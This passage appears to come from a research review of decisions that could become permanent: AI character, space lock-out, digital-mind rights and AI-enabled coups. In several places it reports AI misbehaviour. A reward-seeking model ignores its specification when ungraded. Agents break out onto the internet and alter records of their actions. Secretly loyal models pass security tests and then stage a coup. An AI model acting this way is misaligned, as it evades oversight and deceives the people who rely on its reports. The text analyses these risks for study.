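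They reply that these pressures still leave developers a lot of room. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in meaningful ways, and one company might have no close competitors at the crucial time. Markets also put little pressure on how models behave in rare events. Few customers will choose a model for how it would act in a constitutional crisis, so a developer can improve that behaviour at almost no commercial cost.

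Early choices may also affect the pressures on later systems. People used to AI systems with ethical commitments might be horrified by one that helps with anything legal, while people used to pure tools might resent a refusal. Companies and regulators would then respond to those expectations. This is a more plausible way for early values to survive the replacement of the first systems than direct inheritance between models, because it doesn't require any particular model to last.

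MacAskill and Davidson expect most of the benefit of working on AI character to come before superintelligence. MacAskill made the same point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, and described the character of superintelligence itself as a further, longer-term effect. Their argument for this work is therefore stronger than any argument that today's choices will directly fix the values of superintelligence. Even before superintelligence, AI character could have permanent effects, for instance by determining whether a coup succeeds.

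A model specification is a document, like Claude's constitution, that sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. It could still matter if alignment fails, because failure can be partial. A developer that aims for honesty, deference to people and a lack of long-term ambitions might get a safe system even if its models acquire only some of these traits. A system with the wrong goals might also cooperate with people if it were very risk-averse.

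MacAskill and Davidson add that some of the intended values might survive even in systems that seized power, which could make those systems more reflective or give them better aims. This is harder to rely on because nobody can choose which values would survive. But the o3 results suggest that a model that seeks reward may treat its specification as information about what graders want, and then have no reason to follow it once nobody is grading.

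Researchers could look for evidence that separates the two sides on each point:

| Objection | Evidence that early values last | Evidence that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Models built with the help of different predecessors remain different for many generations, even on new base models | The differences fade steadily or vanish when the base model changes |
| Drift | Models taught the reasons for good conduct remain honest through training that rewards cheating | They side with the grader as often as untaught models |
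| Selection | Companies keep distinct AI characters as competition intensifies, especially in how their models handle rare crises | Characters converge on whatever customers and armies prefer |
| Convergence | Systems with different values still disagree after long reflection | They reach the same values whatever order they hear the arguments in |

The convergence test would be the hardest to interpret, because models trained on similar text might agree for that reason alone. A laboratory could run the drift test now. It could teach one copy of a model the reasons behind its constitution, skip this step for another copy, put both through the same capability training, and then apply the promise-breaking test to saved versions of each.

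## Would early claims to space resources last?

Lists of irreversible decisions tend to group together two claims about space, but either could be true without the other. One is that whoever first uses the solar system's resources might outgrow everyone else's industry over a few decades. The other is that whoever first settles other stars might keep them for good, because a star system may be much easier to defend than to take. This second claim concerns warfare across light years, which nobody has experienced.

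### Outgrowing everyone else

The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that a country or company could use this energy to turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes one way to capture the Sun's energy. Machines on Mercury would start with a square kilometre of solar panels, dig up the planet and turn half of its material into thin mirrors and other equipment orbiting the Sun. These collectors would beam power back to Mercury, speeding up the digging. If each batch of material took five years to process and put into orbit, Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four. A rival who began a similar project four years later would still have most of the digging to do when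 the leader finished.

The gap is wider if machines can copy themselves quickly. Machinery that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, so a rival a year behind has about 0.02% as much. But once the leader has used up the material and sunlight within reach, its growth stops, and a rival who keeps doubling catches up a year later. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader leaves the rival no room to grow or stops the rival from getting into space.

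Growth on Earth might also settle who dominates before anyone has much industry in space. Civilisation now uses only about a ten-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight. If energy use grew a hundredfold, the waste heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. That leaves a lot of room for growth, and output can rise faster than energy use. If larger economies also grow faster, a country with a small early lead could pull decisively ahead through growth on Earth alone. It would then decide what happens in space, including who gets the solar system.

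A country that was behind on Earth could try to overtake the leader by investing in space early. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse expect industry in space to outgrow industry on Earth eventually, because waste heat and other limits will slow growth on Earth first. They therefore examined how a leader might keep its rivals from reaching space, in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (2026).

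### Locking rivals out

In a "soft lock-out", the leader takes scarce and valuable places before anyone else can, without using force. It might fill the best orbits with data centres, since some orbits offer five to seven times as much usable solar energy per square metre as the Earth's surface. It might also occupy the best sites on the Moon. Stone and colleagues estimate that this would add $49–73 billion to a rival's cost of building a comparable presence in space, or 5–7% on a project of about $1 trillion. That would do little to deter a rival who could afford the rest.

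Competition for the lunar sites has already begun. Mehta (2026), in *Can we avoid land-grabs on the Moon through physics and geology*, lists missions to the area around the Moon's south pole. China's Chang'e 7 lander, due to launch in 2027, and a joint Indian and Japanese rover are going to about 89° south. Another Chinese lander, several from the American company Blue Origin and a European rover will aim for sites within a few degrees of there.

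In a "hard lock-out", the leader shoots down other countries' rockets. Stone and colleagues consider interceptors based in orbit that would hit a rocket as it climbed. Satellites in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so the leader would need a large fleet to keep some above each launch site at all times. At existing prices, a system that could attempt this would cost about $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States could afford it, and is already pursuing Golden Dome, a missile-defence system with similar capabilities and an estimated cost of about $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

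Attempting a blockade is much easier than making it work. Stone and colleagues sized the system for today's fixed launch sites, so rivals who launched from more places could force the leader to expand it. Rivals could also launch rockets faster than the interceptors could stop them, attack the satellites, or threaten war on Earth. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, 2026) adds jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on the leader's launch sites to these countermeasures.

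The threat of war may be the most serious of these. A fleet that can destroy cargo rockets might also be able to destroy nuclear missiles, so a nuclear power that saw the fleet as an attempt to disarm it could attack before the system was complete. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

A successful blockade would decide the long-term balance of power only if the leader could maintain it, even as rivals' technology improved, until its own space industry was large enough to outgrow the rest of the world. Stone and colleagues give a probability of about 10% that power in space will simply reflect power on Earth. They give about 85% to growth in space giving the first mover a large lead, slightly increased by lock-out, that a well-resourced rival could still close. They give the remaining 5% or so to a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning complete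 domination with no effective opposition.

These percentages are judgements, and there is little earlier work to check them against. The strategist Everett Dolman argued in 2002 that control of the Earth's orbit would bring dominance on the ground, and others have often costed fleets of interceptors, but Stone and colleagues know of no earlier attempt to put a price on a lock-out. If we accept the figures, the most likely outcome by far is one that rivals could reverse. The unlikely one could still be enough to put lock-out on a list. If domination by one power would lower the value of the future by 2% of the range from extinction to the best civilisation, a 5% chance of it costs

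0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001,

which is exactly MacAskill and Moorhouse's threshold for a grand challenge.

### Six hours of sunlight

Someone who controlled most of the Sun's output could reach other galaxies using very little of that energy. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. A coilgun or similar launcher accelerates the probe, so it carries only what it needs to slow down. They calculated how long a full set of solar collectors would take to power launches to every galaxy within range, and repeated the calculation for a 500-tonne machine based on a cautious design from 1980.

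| How the probe slows down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Launch time, 30-gram machine | Launch time, 500-tonne machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4,390 years |
| No rocket; the expansion of space slows it | 99% | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six-hour figure therefore depends on a machine that nobody knows how to build. With the heavier machine, settling the universe would be a project for many generations, although 11,400 years is still short compared with the life of a star.

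A faster probe launched later can overtake one launched earlier. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take 5 million years to reach it. A probe travelling at 99% of light speed could leave more than 2.4 million years later and still arrive first. An early launch therefore secures a distant galaxy only if the probes already travel about as fast as physics allows.

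### Could the owner of a star keep it?

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that if star systems are defence-dominant, their final distribution would depend heavily on the first one, even if owners later sold some or gave them away. He grants that defenders' advantages have been temporary in the past. Castles and trenches protected armies until someone invented a way to overcome them. The argument for permanence depends on defenders keeping their advantage until no important weapons are left to invent.

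Some of Armstrong and Sandberg's numbers favour the defender. An attacker has to slow down to capture a star system. With a fusion rocket, stopping 30 grams from 80% of light speed takes a probe of more than 13 tonnes, about 450,000 times the mass delivered. The defender can use everything already in the system, including the whole energy output of its star.

An attacker who only wants to destroy a target doesn't have to slow down before reaching it. One kilogram moving at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and the target would have very little warning. So a star system may be hard to conquer but easy to devastate. Borders might then survive for billions of years while the most ruthless groups extracted concessions from everyone else by threatening destruction.

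Many people think attackers have the advantage in Earth orbit. *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, a RAND report by McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas, lists this perception among the reasons military planners should be clear about what they mean by moving first. Satellites are fragile and only minutes away from their enemies, so their vulnerability is weak evidence about war between stars. It is more relevant to the early contest over the solar system, where a first mover's equipment could be just as exposed.

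Even where nobody can seize what others own, competitors might waste a great deal on getting there first. Hanson's argument about settlers who put everything into rapid expansion has a simple version with two players. Suppose two groups each have 100 units of resources and want an unclaimed region worth 200. Each burns some of its own resources in the race and wins a share of the region equal to its share of the total burned. A group that burns *x* while its rival burns *y* ends up with

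100 − *x* + 200 × *x*/(*x* + *y*).

If each group makes its best response to the other, both burn 50, split the region and finish with 150 each. They would have had 200 each if they had divided it peacefully. A group that burns only 10 while the other burns 50 does even worse. It ends up with about 123, and the other gets about 217.

This model assumes that burning more resources always wins more, which may be false close to the speed of light. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about 3.5 times the energy and gets a probe to Andromeda only 23,000 years sooner. Once everyone's probes are nearly that fast, extra speed may not be worth much. A group could still spend its resources on more ships, or on weapons to escort them. It is unsettled whether a race would consume a tiny or a large fraction of the available resources, or how it would affect who ends up owning what.

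*Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests that distance might reduce conflict by leaving settlements with nothing to fight about, much as Bolivia and Bhutan have no wars because they have so little to do with each other. The essay also warns that a settlement safe from physical attack could still receive a harmful ideology or a misaligned AI at the speed of light. Even if ownership of a star system were secure, its inhabitants' values could still change.

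No one has yet shown that star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, and 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* lists the balance between attack and defence among settlements as an open research question. The claim is plausible enough to plan for, but anyone who lists the first allocation of stars as permanent should state that this depends on an untested assumption about weapons.

### Whose power would each rule fix?

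If the first allocation did last, it would preserve the advantage of whoever the allocation rule favoured at the time. First come, first served would favour whoever was best at launching spacecraft when settlement began. MacAskill calls this rule "seizers keepers" and thinks the world could easily end up with it without anyone choosing it. An auction would favour whoever was richest when it was held. Negotiators might instead agree on a principle, such as equal shares for everyone.

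The United States shows how much the choice could matter. According to the Forethought podcast, it could soon have around 99% of the world's launch capacity, but it produces about a quarter of the world's output and has about 4% of its people.

| Rule | What decides the shares | Rough US share today |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Ability to launch | Up to 99% |
| Auction | Wealth | 25% |
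| Equal shares | Number of people | 4% |

These shares would be very different after an intelligence explosion, so the timing of an allocation could matter as much as the rule. A principled rule can also go badly wrong. For example, if copies of digital minds counted as people, equal shares would reward whoever could create the most copies. Governments would also have to agree on the principle, and the United States has little reason to do so if it expects to win nearly everything without an agreement.

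### What the treaties leave open

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body as territory, but it is much less clear about what companies may do there. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have set stricter rules for natural resources, but the main space powers never joined. According to 80,000 Hours, countries have since begun to write their own rules. A US law of 2015 recognises the property rights of American citizens and companies in space resources, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws to attract mining companies.

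The Artemis Accords are non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020. Dozens of countries have joined since. The signatories hold that extracting resources doesn't in itself amount to claiming territory. They also plan to declare "safety zones" around their operations, which others should avoid disturbing. The Accords don't limit the size of these zones. China and Russia haven't signed and plan a lunar base with its own rules.

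None of these agreements limits how much sunlight anyone may collect. A country could surround the Sun with collectors and shade everyone else's without claiming any territory. The treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, so it would allow a fleet of conventional interceptors. In *Freedom in outer space at risk*, the peace organisation Project Ploughshares worries that, without clearer rules, countries could lose their guaranteed access to space.

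MacAskill suggests that governments could ban the ownership or use of certain space resources, require international approval for each claim, sign non-binding agreements like the Artemis Accords, or encourage a norm against large claims. A rule might cover the number of objects in orbit, resources elsewhere in the solar system, or everything beyond it. He would make some rules temporary, and others might take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's economy.

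That last trigger would need careful wording. The space industry already makes up about 0.6% of the world economy, mainly through services such as communications and navigation. If those services count, the rule could take effect before anyone has mined an asteroid.

Powerful countries might also ignore earlier agreements. In 1494 Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands between themselves, but England, France and the Netherlands never accepted the arrangement and founded colonies where they could. Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice. 80,000 Hours thinks later decisions could easily override today's work on space governance, especially if serious settlement is far away or transformative AI changes the political order first. An early rule that did last might also be worse than one that better-informed people would have written later.

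Written rules could still have some influence by giving negotiators a starting point when large claims become possible. Governments may find distant questions relatively easy to agree on, because they care little about gains that are centuries away and can concede them to show goodwill. But a country that gave up claims to other stars because they seemed worthless might want them back once its probes were ready.

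### What a delay would cost

Waiting puts some galaxies permanently out of reach because space is expanding. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, or about three galaxies out of some 20 billion. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of them out of reach, and waiting 100 million years about 2%. The loss becomes large only with delays of around a billion years, when it reaches about a fifth.

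Forethought has suggested a moratorium on interstellar travel until 2100, which would put about 220 galaxies out of reach. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worth it if it made the ships faster, the launch more likely to succeed, or the resulting civilisation better by one part in five billion. His figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

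This is a very strong argument for waiting, provided everyone waits. A country that delays on its own might lose every star that its rivals reach first, so its leaders won't be reassured that humanity would lose only a few hundred galaxies by waiting. They would need to be confident that nobody else was preparing to launch.

That would be easy to check for some designs. Getting one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-powered probes up to speed takes about one and a half times the energy the world now uses in a year, and no one could build the necessary power supply in secret. The 5-kilogram antimatter probe would be much harder for inspectors to detect, because it needs less energy than the world uses in two days.

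## Could a decision on the rights of digital minds be taken back?

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital minds, because they can multiply much faster than people, live in places that would kill a human body, and travel between stars more easily. A lasting decision about their legal status would then affect most of the beings who ever live.

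MacAskill describes two ways an early decision could last. A government might have AGI enforce its laws on AI rights indefinitely. Or people might get used to an arrangement that benefits them, such as owning AI systems outright, and refuse to give it up.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gives reasons to expect that societies will decide badly. Nobody knows what makes a system conscious, so companies will probably build vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether they can suffer. Even a complete science of consciousness would not settle what counts as death for a mind that can restart from a saved copy, or how much weight to give a thousand nearly identical copies. Commercial pressure will also distort the evidence, because customers want companions that seem to have feelings, while owners benefit from systems that deny having feelings or claim to prefer servitude.

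A legislature could grant digital minds some rights without others. Many countries protect animals from cruelty but don't let them own property. Companies can own property, sign contracts and sue, but can't vote. Some rights would be harder to take back than others, depending largely on what they allow their holders to do.

### Protection from cruelty

Welfare protections limit what people may do to a digital mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a right not to be tortured and an option to be turned off on request. A legislature could repeal such rules by an ordinary vote, and minds with no other rights would have no legal way to resist. They would depend on sympathetic people to defend them, perhaps including those attached to AI companions.

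A company can drop its own rules even more easily. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. CBS News's *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. It doesn't apply to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or model testing. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) adds that the policy doesn't explicitly mention "model welfare". The ban is a condition Anthropic sets for its customers, which Claude can't enforce and Anthropic could delete.

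A later government could also ban cruelty that an earlier one had allowed, but it couldn't undo the suffering. Delay is especially harmful if the number of mistreated minds is growing fast. If it doubles every month, about half of all the suffering so far will have happened in the latest month, and a ban one month earlier would have prevented that half.

Industries may also come to depend on digital minds being unprotected. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare AI systems designed for maximum output to factory-farmed chickens, which now grow about four times as fast as they did in the 1950s. Factory farms slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year. Farmers, meat companies and shoppers used to low prices have reasons to oppose stricter rules.

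### Does protecting AI make it harder to control?

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, thinks even talk of protecting AI systems is dangerous. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) objects to Anthropic training Claude on a constitution that describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. He argues that a system trained to think it may be conscious will act as though it is entitled to freedoms, and that people may be unable to control it.

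He also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular. If training teaches Claude to express uncertainty about its inner life, that uncertainty is not evidence about whether it has one. The objection is good, but it applies equally to a model that a company has trained to deny having feelings, so neither model's testimony can settle whether it needs protection.

Suleyman's evidence about control is weaker. He cites an incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, told to maximise their score on a test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and altered records of what they had done. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that people were violating their rights. But in his account the agents were pursuing a test score, so the incident mainly shows how hard capable agents are to control even without that belief.

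MacAskill and Moorhouse think rights could make AI systems harder or easier to control. AI systems with more freedom would start from a stronger position if they tried to take over. But they might have less reason to try, or to deceive people, if they could pursue their goals openly. A laboratory could test part of this by training two copies of a model, one with the passages on moral status and one without, and comparing how often each resists correction.

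Some protections would conflict with safety work regardless of what the models believed. For example, a strict welfare law could forbid the constant testing and resetting that guards against value drift.

Suleyman also thinks consciousness probably requires a living body. If he is right, withholding protection harms no one. He says flatly that AI systems don't suffer, but acknowledges that the science of consciousness isn't settled. EconoTimes reported in *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) that Microsoft wouldn't adopt measures like Anthropic's, and that Suleyman would oppose them as long as he held his post.

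### Wages, property and contracts

Economic rights would let a digital mind earn wages, own property, make contracts and sue those who harmed it. MacAskill thinks there may soon be economic arguments for giving AI agents at least the rights that corporations have.

To withdraw property and contract rights from digital minds, a government would have to decide who got their savings and what happened to their contracts. Wealthy digital minds could pay lawyers and lobbyists to fight the change, and they would have human allies. For instance, a bank that had lent to an AI-run business might never be repaid if the business could no longer own anything.

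Most digital minds might not be wealthy, though. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that wages could fall towards the cost of running the hardware if people keep making digital minds for as long as each new one pays for itself. Minds on such wages would have little money left to defend their rights, and humans competing with them might not earn enough to live on.

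If digital minds don't receive economic rights, their owners will have a large income to protect. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament agreed to pay the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The people it freed received no compensation. Companies that had built their business on unpaid AI labour could demand similar compensation, or use their profits to prevent AI systems from gaining economic rights. This comparison is about the owners' interests and leaves open whether AI systems have any of their own.

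MacAskill expects AI companies to train their systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can go on owning them and keep as much as possible of the value they produce. He thinks this may silence the most obvious advocates for those rights, the systems themselves.

Paying AI systems could also slow the intelligence explosion, because developers would have to pay for the systems' research labour as well as the cost of running them. MacAskill lists this among the possible benefits, but thinks a rule requiring payment would probably need international agreement, since any country that adopted it alone would fall behind those that didn't. He also thinks it would be very difficult to verify and enforce.

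### Votes for minds that can copy themselves

The vote is the hardest right to take back, because those who hold it can vote against losing it. Digital minds could also multiply faster than any human group. Suppose a world government gives the vote to 1,000 AI systems and to every copy they make. If their number doubles every month, they will outnumber human voters after 23 months, even if all 8.3 billion living people can vote.

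| Months after the decision | Voting AI systems | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.1 million | 0.05% |
| 20 | 1.0 billion | 11% |
| 22 | 4.2 billion | 34% |
| 23 | 8.4 billion | 50.3% |
| 24 | 16.8 billion | 67% |

After a year, only about one voter in 2,000 is digital, and giving them the vote still looks harmless. If changing the constitution takes a two-thirds majority, digital voters can block a change after 22 months and pass one by themselves after 24. Copies would probably agree on keeping the vote, even if they disagreed about most policies.

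Monthly doubling is much faster than recent trends. If the systems instead multiplied 25-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated for AI researchers, they would outnumber people in about five years, which is only about one term of office in many countries.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that control of the government would bring control of taxes, benefits and property law. Equal benefits would be hard to fund even if digital minds had no votes. Suppose governments pay every person a basic income of $1,000 a year from a fixed budget. Once 8.4 billion digital minds also qualify, the payment falls to about $500, and after the digital population doubles ten more times, it is less than a dollar. Their work might increase tax revenue, but revenue would have to grow as fast as the total population to keep the payment from falling.

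One solution would be to make a mind share its vote with the copies it creates. The total would then stay at 1,000 votes, however many copies existed. After 23 months, each system would have about one eight-millionth of a vote. Sharing a vote seems reasonable for copies made yesterday, but less so for those that have lived separately for years and become different individuals. Governments could instead limit copying through permits, or require anyone who makes a copy to set aside enough money to support it.

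Shulman and Bostrom test such limits by asking whether we would accept them for ourselves. They think societies would restrict reproduction and change their voting rules if people could have a baby every few minutes or copy themselves at will. A limit that passes this test doesn't treat digital minds as inferior merely because of what they are made of. But a government would have to adopt the limit before giving digital minds the vote, because they might later reject it.

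They also argue that people and digital minds could both do very well if they shared resources unequally. If digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and people 0.01%, total wellbeing would be almost as high as if digital minds had everything. People might still get at least 90% of what they could hope for, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. It would be hard to make this bargain last when people are a tiny minority. One suggestion is to create digital minds that want to uphold it.

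### Rights that expire

MacAskill includes AI rights among the questions that people aren't yet wise enough to answer, so he suggests that major laws on these questions should expire unless legislators renew them. A major law on AI rights would then come up for review automatically, whether it granted rights or withheld them.

He adds that a law's term could depend on the amount of computation carried out instead of on calendar years. This matters because a mind running 1,000 times as fast as a human brain would experience a 20-year law as lasting 20,000 years.

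An expiry date would do little to correct a mistaken grant of voting rights if the new voters could vote on renewal. In the example above, digital minds would have been a majority for about 18 years by the time a 20-year law came up for review. Temporary voting rights therefore need either a limit on copying or a rule about who decides on renewal. Temporary welfare protections carry the opposite risk, because legislators might let them lapse through neglect and the minds they protect could not stop it.

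### Laws that deny personhood

American states have mostly legislated in the other direction, denying AI legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists such laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Tennessee followed on 28 April 2026 with a bill that excludes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's laws. The bill passed the House 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

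Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) recorded a favourable committee report on it by 20 April. An Ohio bill, which went to a House committee in September 2025, would also declare that AI systems are not sentient, according to its title on LegiList, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.

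The sponsor of the Oklahoma bill, Cody Maynard, is mainly worried about liability. In Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he gives the example of a company that blames its self-driving software for a crash to avoid responsibility. This is a sensible concern, but addressing it doesn't require a ruling on personhood, since employers are often liable for what their employees do at work even though employees are people.

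A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute that denies AI personhood, so The Regulatory Review goes too far when it criticises such laws for closing the question permanently. A state that excludes AI from the word "person" could also still protect it in other ways, for example by banning cruelty towards it, as states do for animals. The Ohio bill would make this harder, because its declaration would contradict the main reason for such a ban. However, the votes in Tennessee and Oklahoma suggest that a campaign for repeal would currently find few supporters.

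### Why the entry might not belong

Legislatures have reversed decisions about legal status before. New Jersey let women who owned enough property vote from 1776, took the vote away in 1807, and had to accept women's suffrage in 1920. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. These examples suggest that neither granting nor denying rights has to be final.

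In these cases, whether rights could be taken back depended on whether the people who held them could resist. New Jersey's women were too few to keep the vote once the legislature turned against them. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, by contrast, people who had escaped slavery fought the army Napoleon sent and founded the independent state of Haiti in 1804. Digital minds with only welfare protections would be less able to resist than New Jersey's women were, but digital minds that could vote and copy themselves without limit could soon be far more able to.

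Another objection is that whoever holds power will decide what rights AIs have. If misaligned AI systems take over, they will choose their own rights and people's. A global dictator could ignore whatever earlier legislatures had decided. On this view, AI rights depend on two other entries, AI takeover and the concentration of human power, and don't need a separate entry. MacAskill's judgement that early decisions about space are quite a bit more likely to last than those about AI rights gives this view some support.

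The objection works better for welfare protections than for votes or property, which are themselves forms of power. A decision to let digital minds vote could determine who governs, and so who makes every later decision about rights. Giving votes to minds that can copy themselves is therefore a strong candidate for the list of irreversible decisions. Waiting until people know more keeps both options open, but minds that deserved a vote would go without one in the meantime, and their owners would have longer to organise against change.

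Keeping options open is a reason to protect digital minds from cruelty early. If a government bans needless cruelty to AI systems and later learns that they feel nothing, it can repeal the ban with little harm done, provided the ban allowed safety testing.

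## Would a world government, an AI-enforced treaty or a handover to AI be permanent?

Governments usually lose power because foreigners defeat or outcompete them, or because the people they rely on at home stop cooperating. Japan's shoguns kept most foreigners out for over two centuries, but fell within 15 years of the arrival of American warships in 1853. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and if its army and civil service were automated, it would need very little cooperation from its people.

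A regime without outside competition would not necessarily be permanent. MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that even a world dictator might later choose to give up power.

### Rulers who need no supporters

Every dictator so far has depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which advanced AI could free a would-be ruler from them:

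- Loyalty to one person: a head of state or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only him.
- Secret loyalty: the head of an AI company tells its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models design later ones, which may end up in military robots that pass every security test and then carry out a coup.
- Exclusive access: a few officials or executives keep the most capable systems to themselves, and use them for weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking until they are strong enough to take over.

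The conditions that make such a coup possible would also help the new regime last. AI workers would make strikes ineffective, and they could replace even the people who helped the ruler seize power, who would otherwise be well placed to remove him.

Armies could end up under one person's control without anyone planning a coup. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) starts with drones replacing the human wingmen who fly alongside a piloted aircraft and could question an order. Next, a machine coordinates the swarm, and then another machine coordinates several swarms. Each step removes people who could refuse. If only the top commander remains, anyone who captures that position, by hacking or by a coup, controls the whole force.

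Countries with nuclear weapons have faced a similar problem. They use codes to confirm that orders are genuine, limit how much of the force a single post can reach, and may require more than one person to approve a launch. Torges expects commanders to welcome codes and limits, because these protect their own control, but often to resist needing a second person's approval or having AI soldiers that refuse illegal orders. An automated army could therefore become easier for its commander to misuse even as it becomes harder for outsiders to steal.

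In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), Torges estimates a roughly 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will come to control humanity's future, assuming that people build superintelligence by 2100 and can make AI systems reliably obey them. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would get about 11.5% for the routes he considers.

The number is based on gut estimates, some of which he feeds through a simple model, so his reasons are more useful than the total. He thinks most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. He gives company-led routes about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it.

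### How an AI project could become a government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe how a world government could form without countries negotiating one. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The board would then govern the world, and could decide whether to give any of that power back.

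They consider this one possibility among several. AI progress may slow down, or rivals may soon catch up. Other governments could also threaten war, or withhold chipmaking equipment, until they received a copy of the model.

If the first project might become a world government, its constitution matters much more than an ordinary research agreement would. MacAskill and Hadshar tentatively favour a coalition of democratic governments, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. They would give each country a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries don't get far more power per person. Fixed shares would stop a member from gaining power by creating digital citizens as fast as possible. But the shares could become very unfair as populations changed, which is one reason to renegotiate them.

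MacAskill and Hadshar's case for leaving some countries out is more debatable. As a rough guide to the gain in moral diversity, they use how many times the number of people represented multiplies. Going from one ruler to 100 million people multiplies it by 100 million, while going from there to all 8 billion multiplies it by only 80. But representing only 100 million people would leave nearly 99% of humanity without a say. They also worry that a global democracy might choose authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought government by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

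### Treaties that machines enforce

Two rivals could also make an arrangement permanent without merging. MacAskill suggests in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that both could build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty, and let each other verify this. Suppose the United States and China agreed to divide the Sun's energy equally. If an American president later ordered a fleet to seize more, the fleet's AI would refuse.

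Countries might want such a treaty because it would spare them the waste of economic conflict or war. MacAskill expects some AI-enforced treaties to benefit both sides, though these needn't last indefinitely.

Verification is the hard part, because inspectors would have to find every relevant machine and understand an AGI's goals from its weights, which nobody can yet do reliably. They could miss a hidden robot factory or a secret loyalty of the kind that Davidson and colleagues describe.

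If verification did work, the treaty's permanence would depend on its wording, as with an AGI-enforced constitution. If the negotiators left no way to amend it, the machines would keep enforcing the original terms even if everyone in both countries later wanted to change them.

### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

Any of these arrangements might last through MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers use each period of secure power to secure a longer one. Suppose the first term lasts 10 years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the rulers always have a 95% chance of completing the current term. Twenty terms would last

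10 × (2²⁰ − 1) ≈ 10.5 million years,

and the chance of completing them all is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

The result depends heavily on the odds for each term.

| Chance of completing each term | 5 terms (310 years) | 10 terms (10,230 years) | 20 terms (10.5 million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Keeping the odds constant while the terms grow is a strong assumption. In the 95% case, the yearly risk of losing power starts at about one in 200 and has to halve every term, reaching about one in 100 million by the twentieth. If the yearly risk stayed at one in 200, the rulers would have a 20% chance of lasting five terms and practically no chance of lasting ten.

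Even a regime that kept a 95% chance of surviving each term would eventually fall, because it would face the same 5% risk every term. It could have a chance of lasting indefinitely only if that risk kept falling. If the risk was 5% in the first term and halved in each later one, the chance of never losing power would be about 90%.

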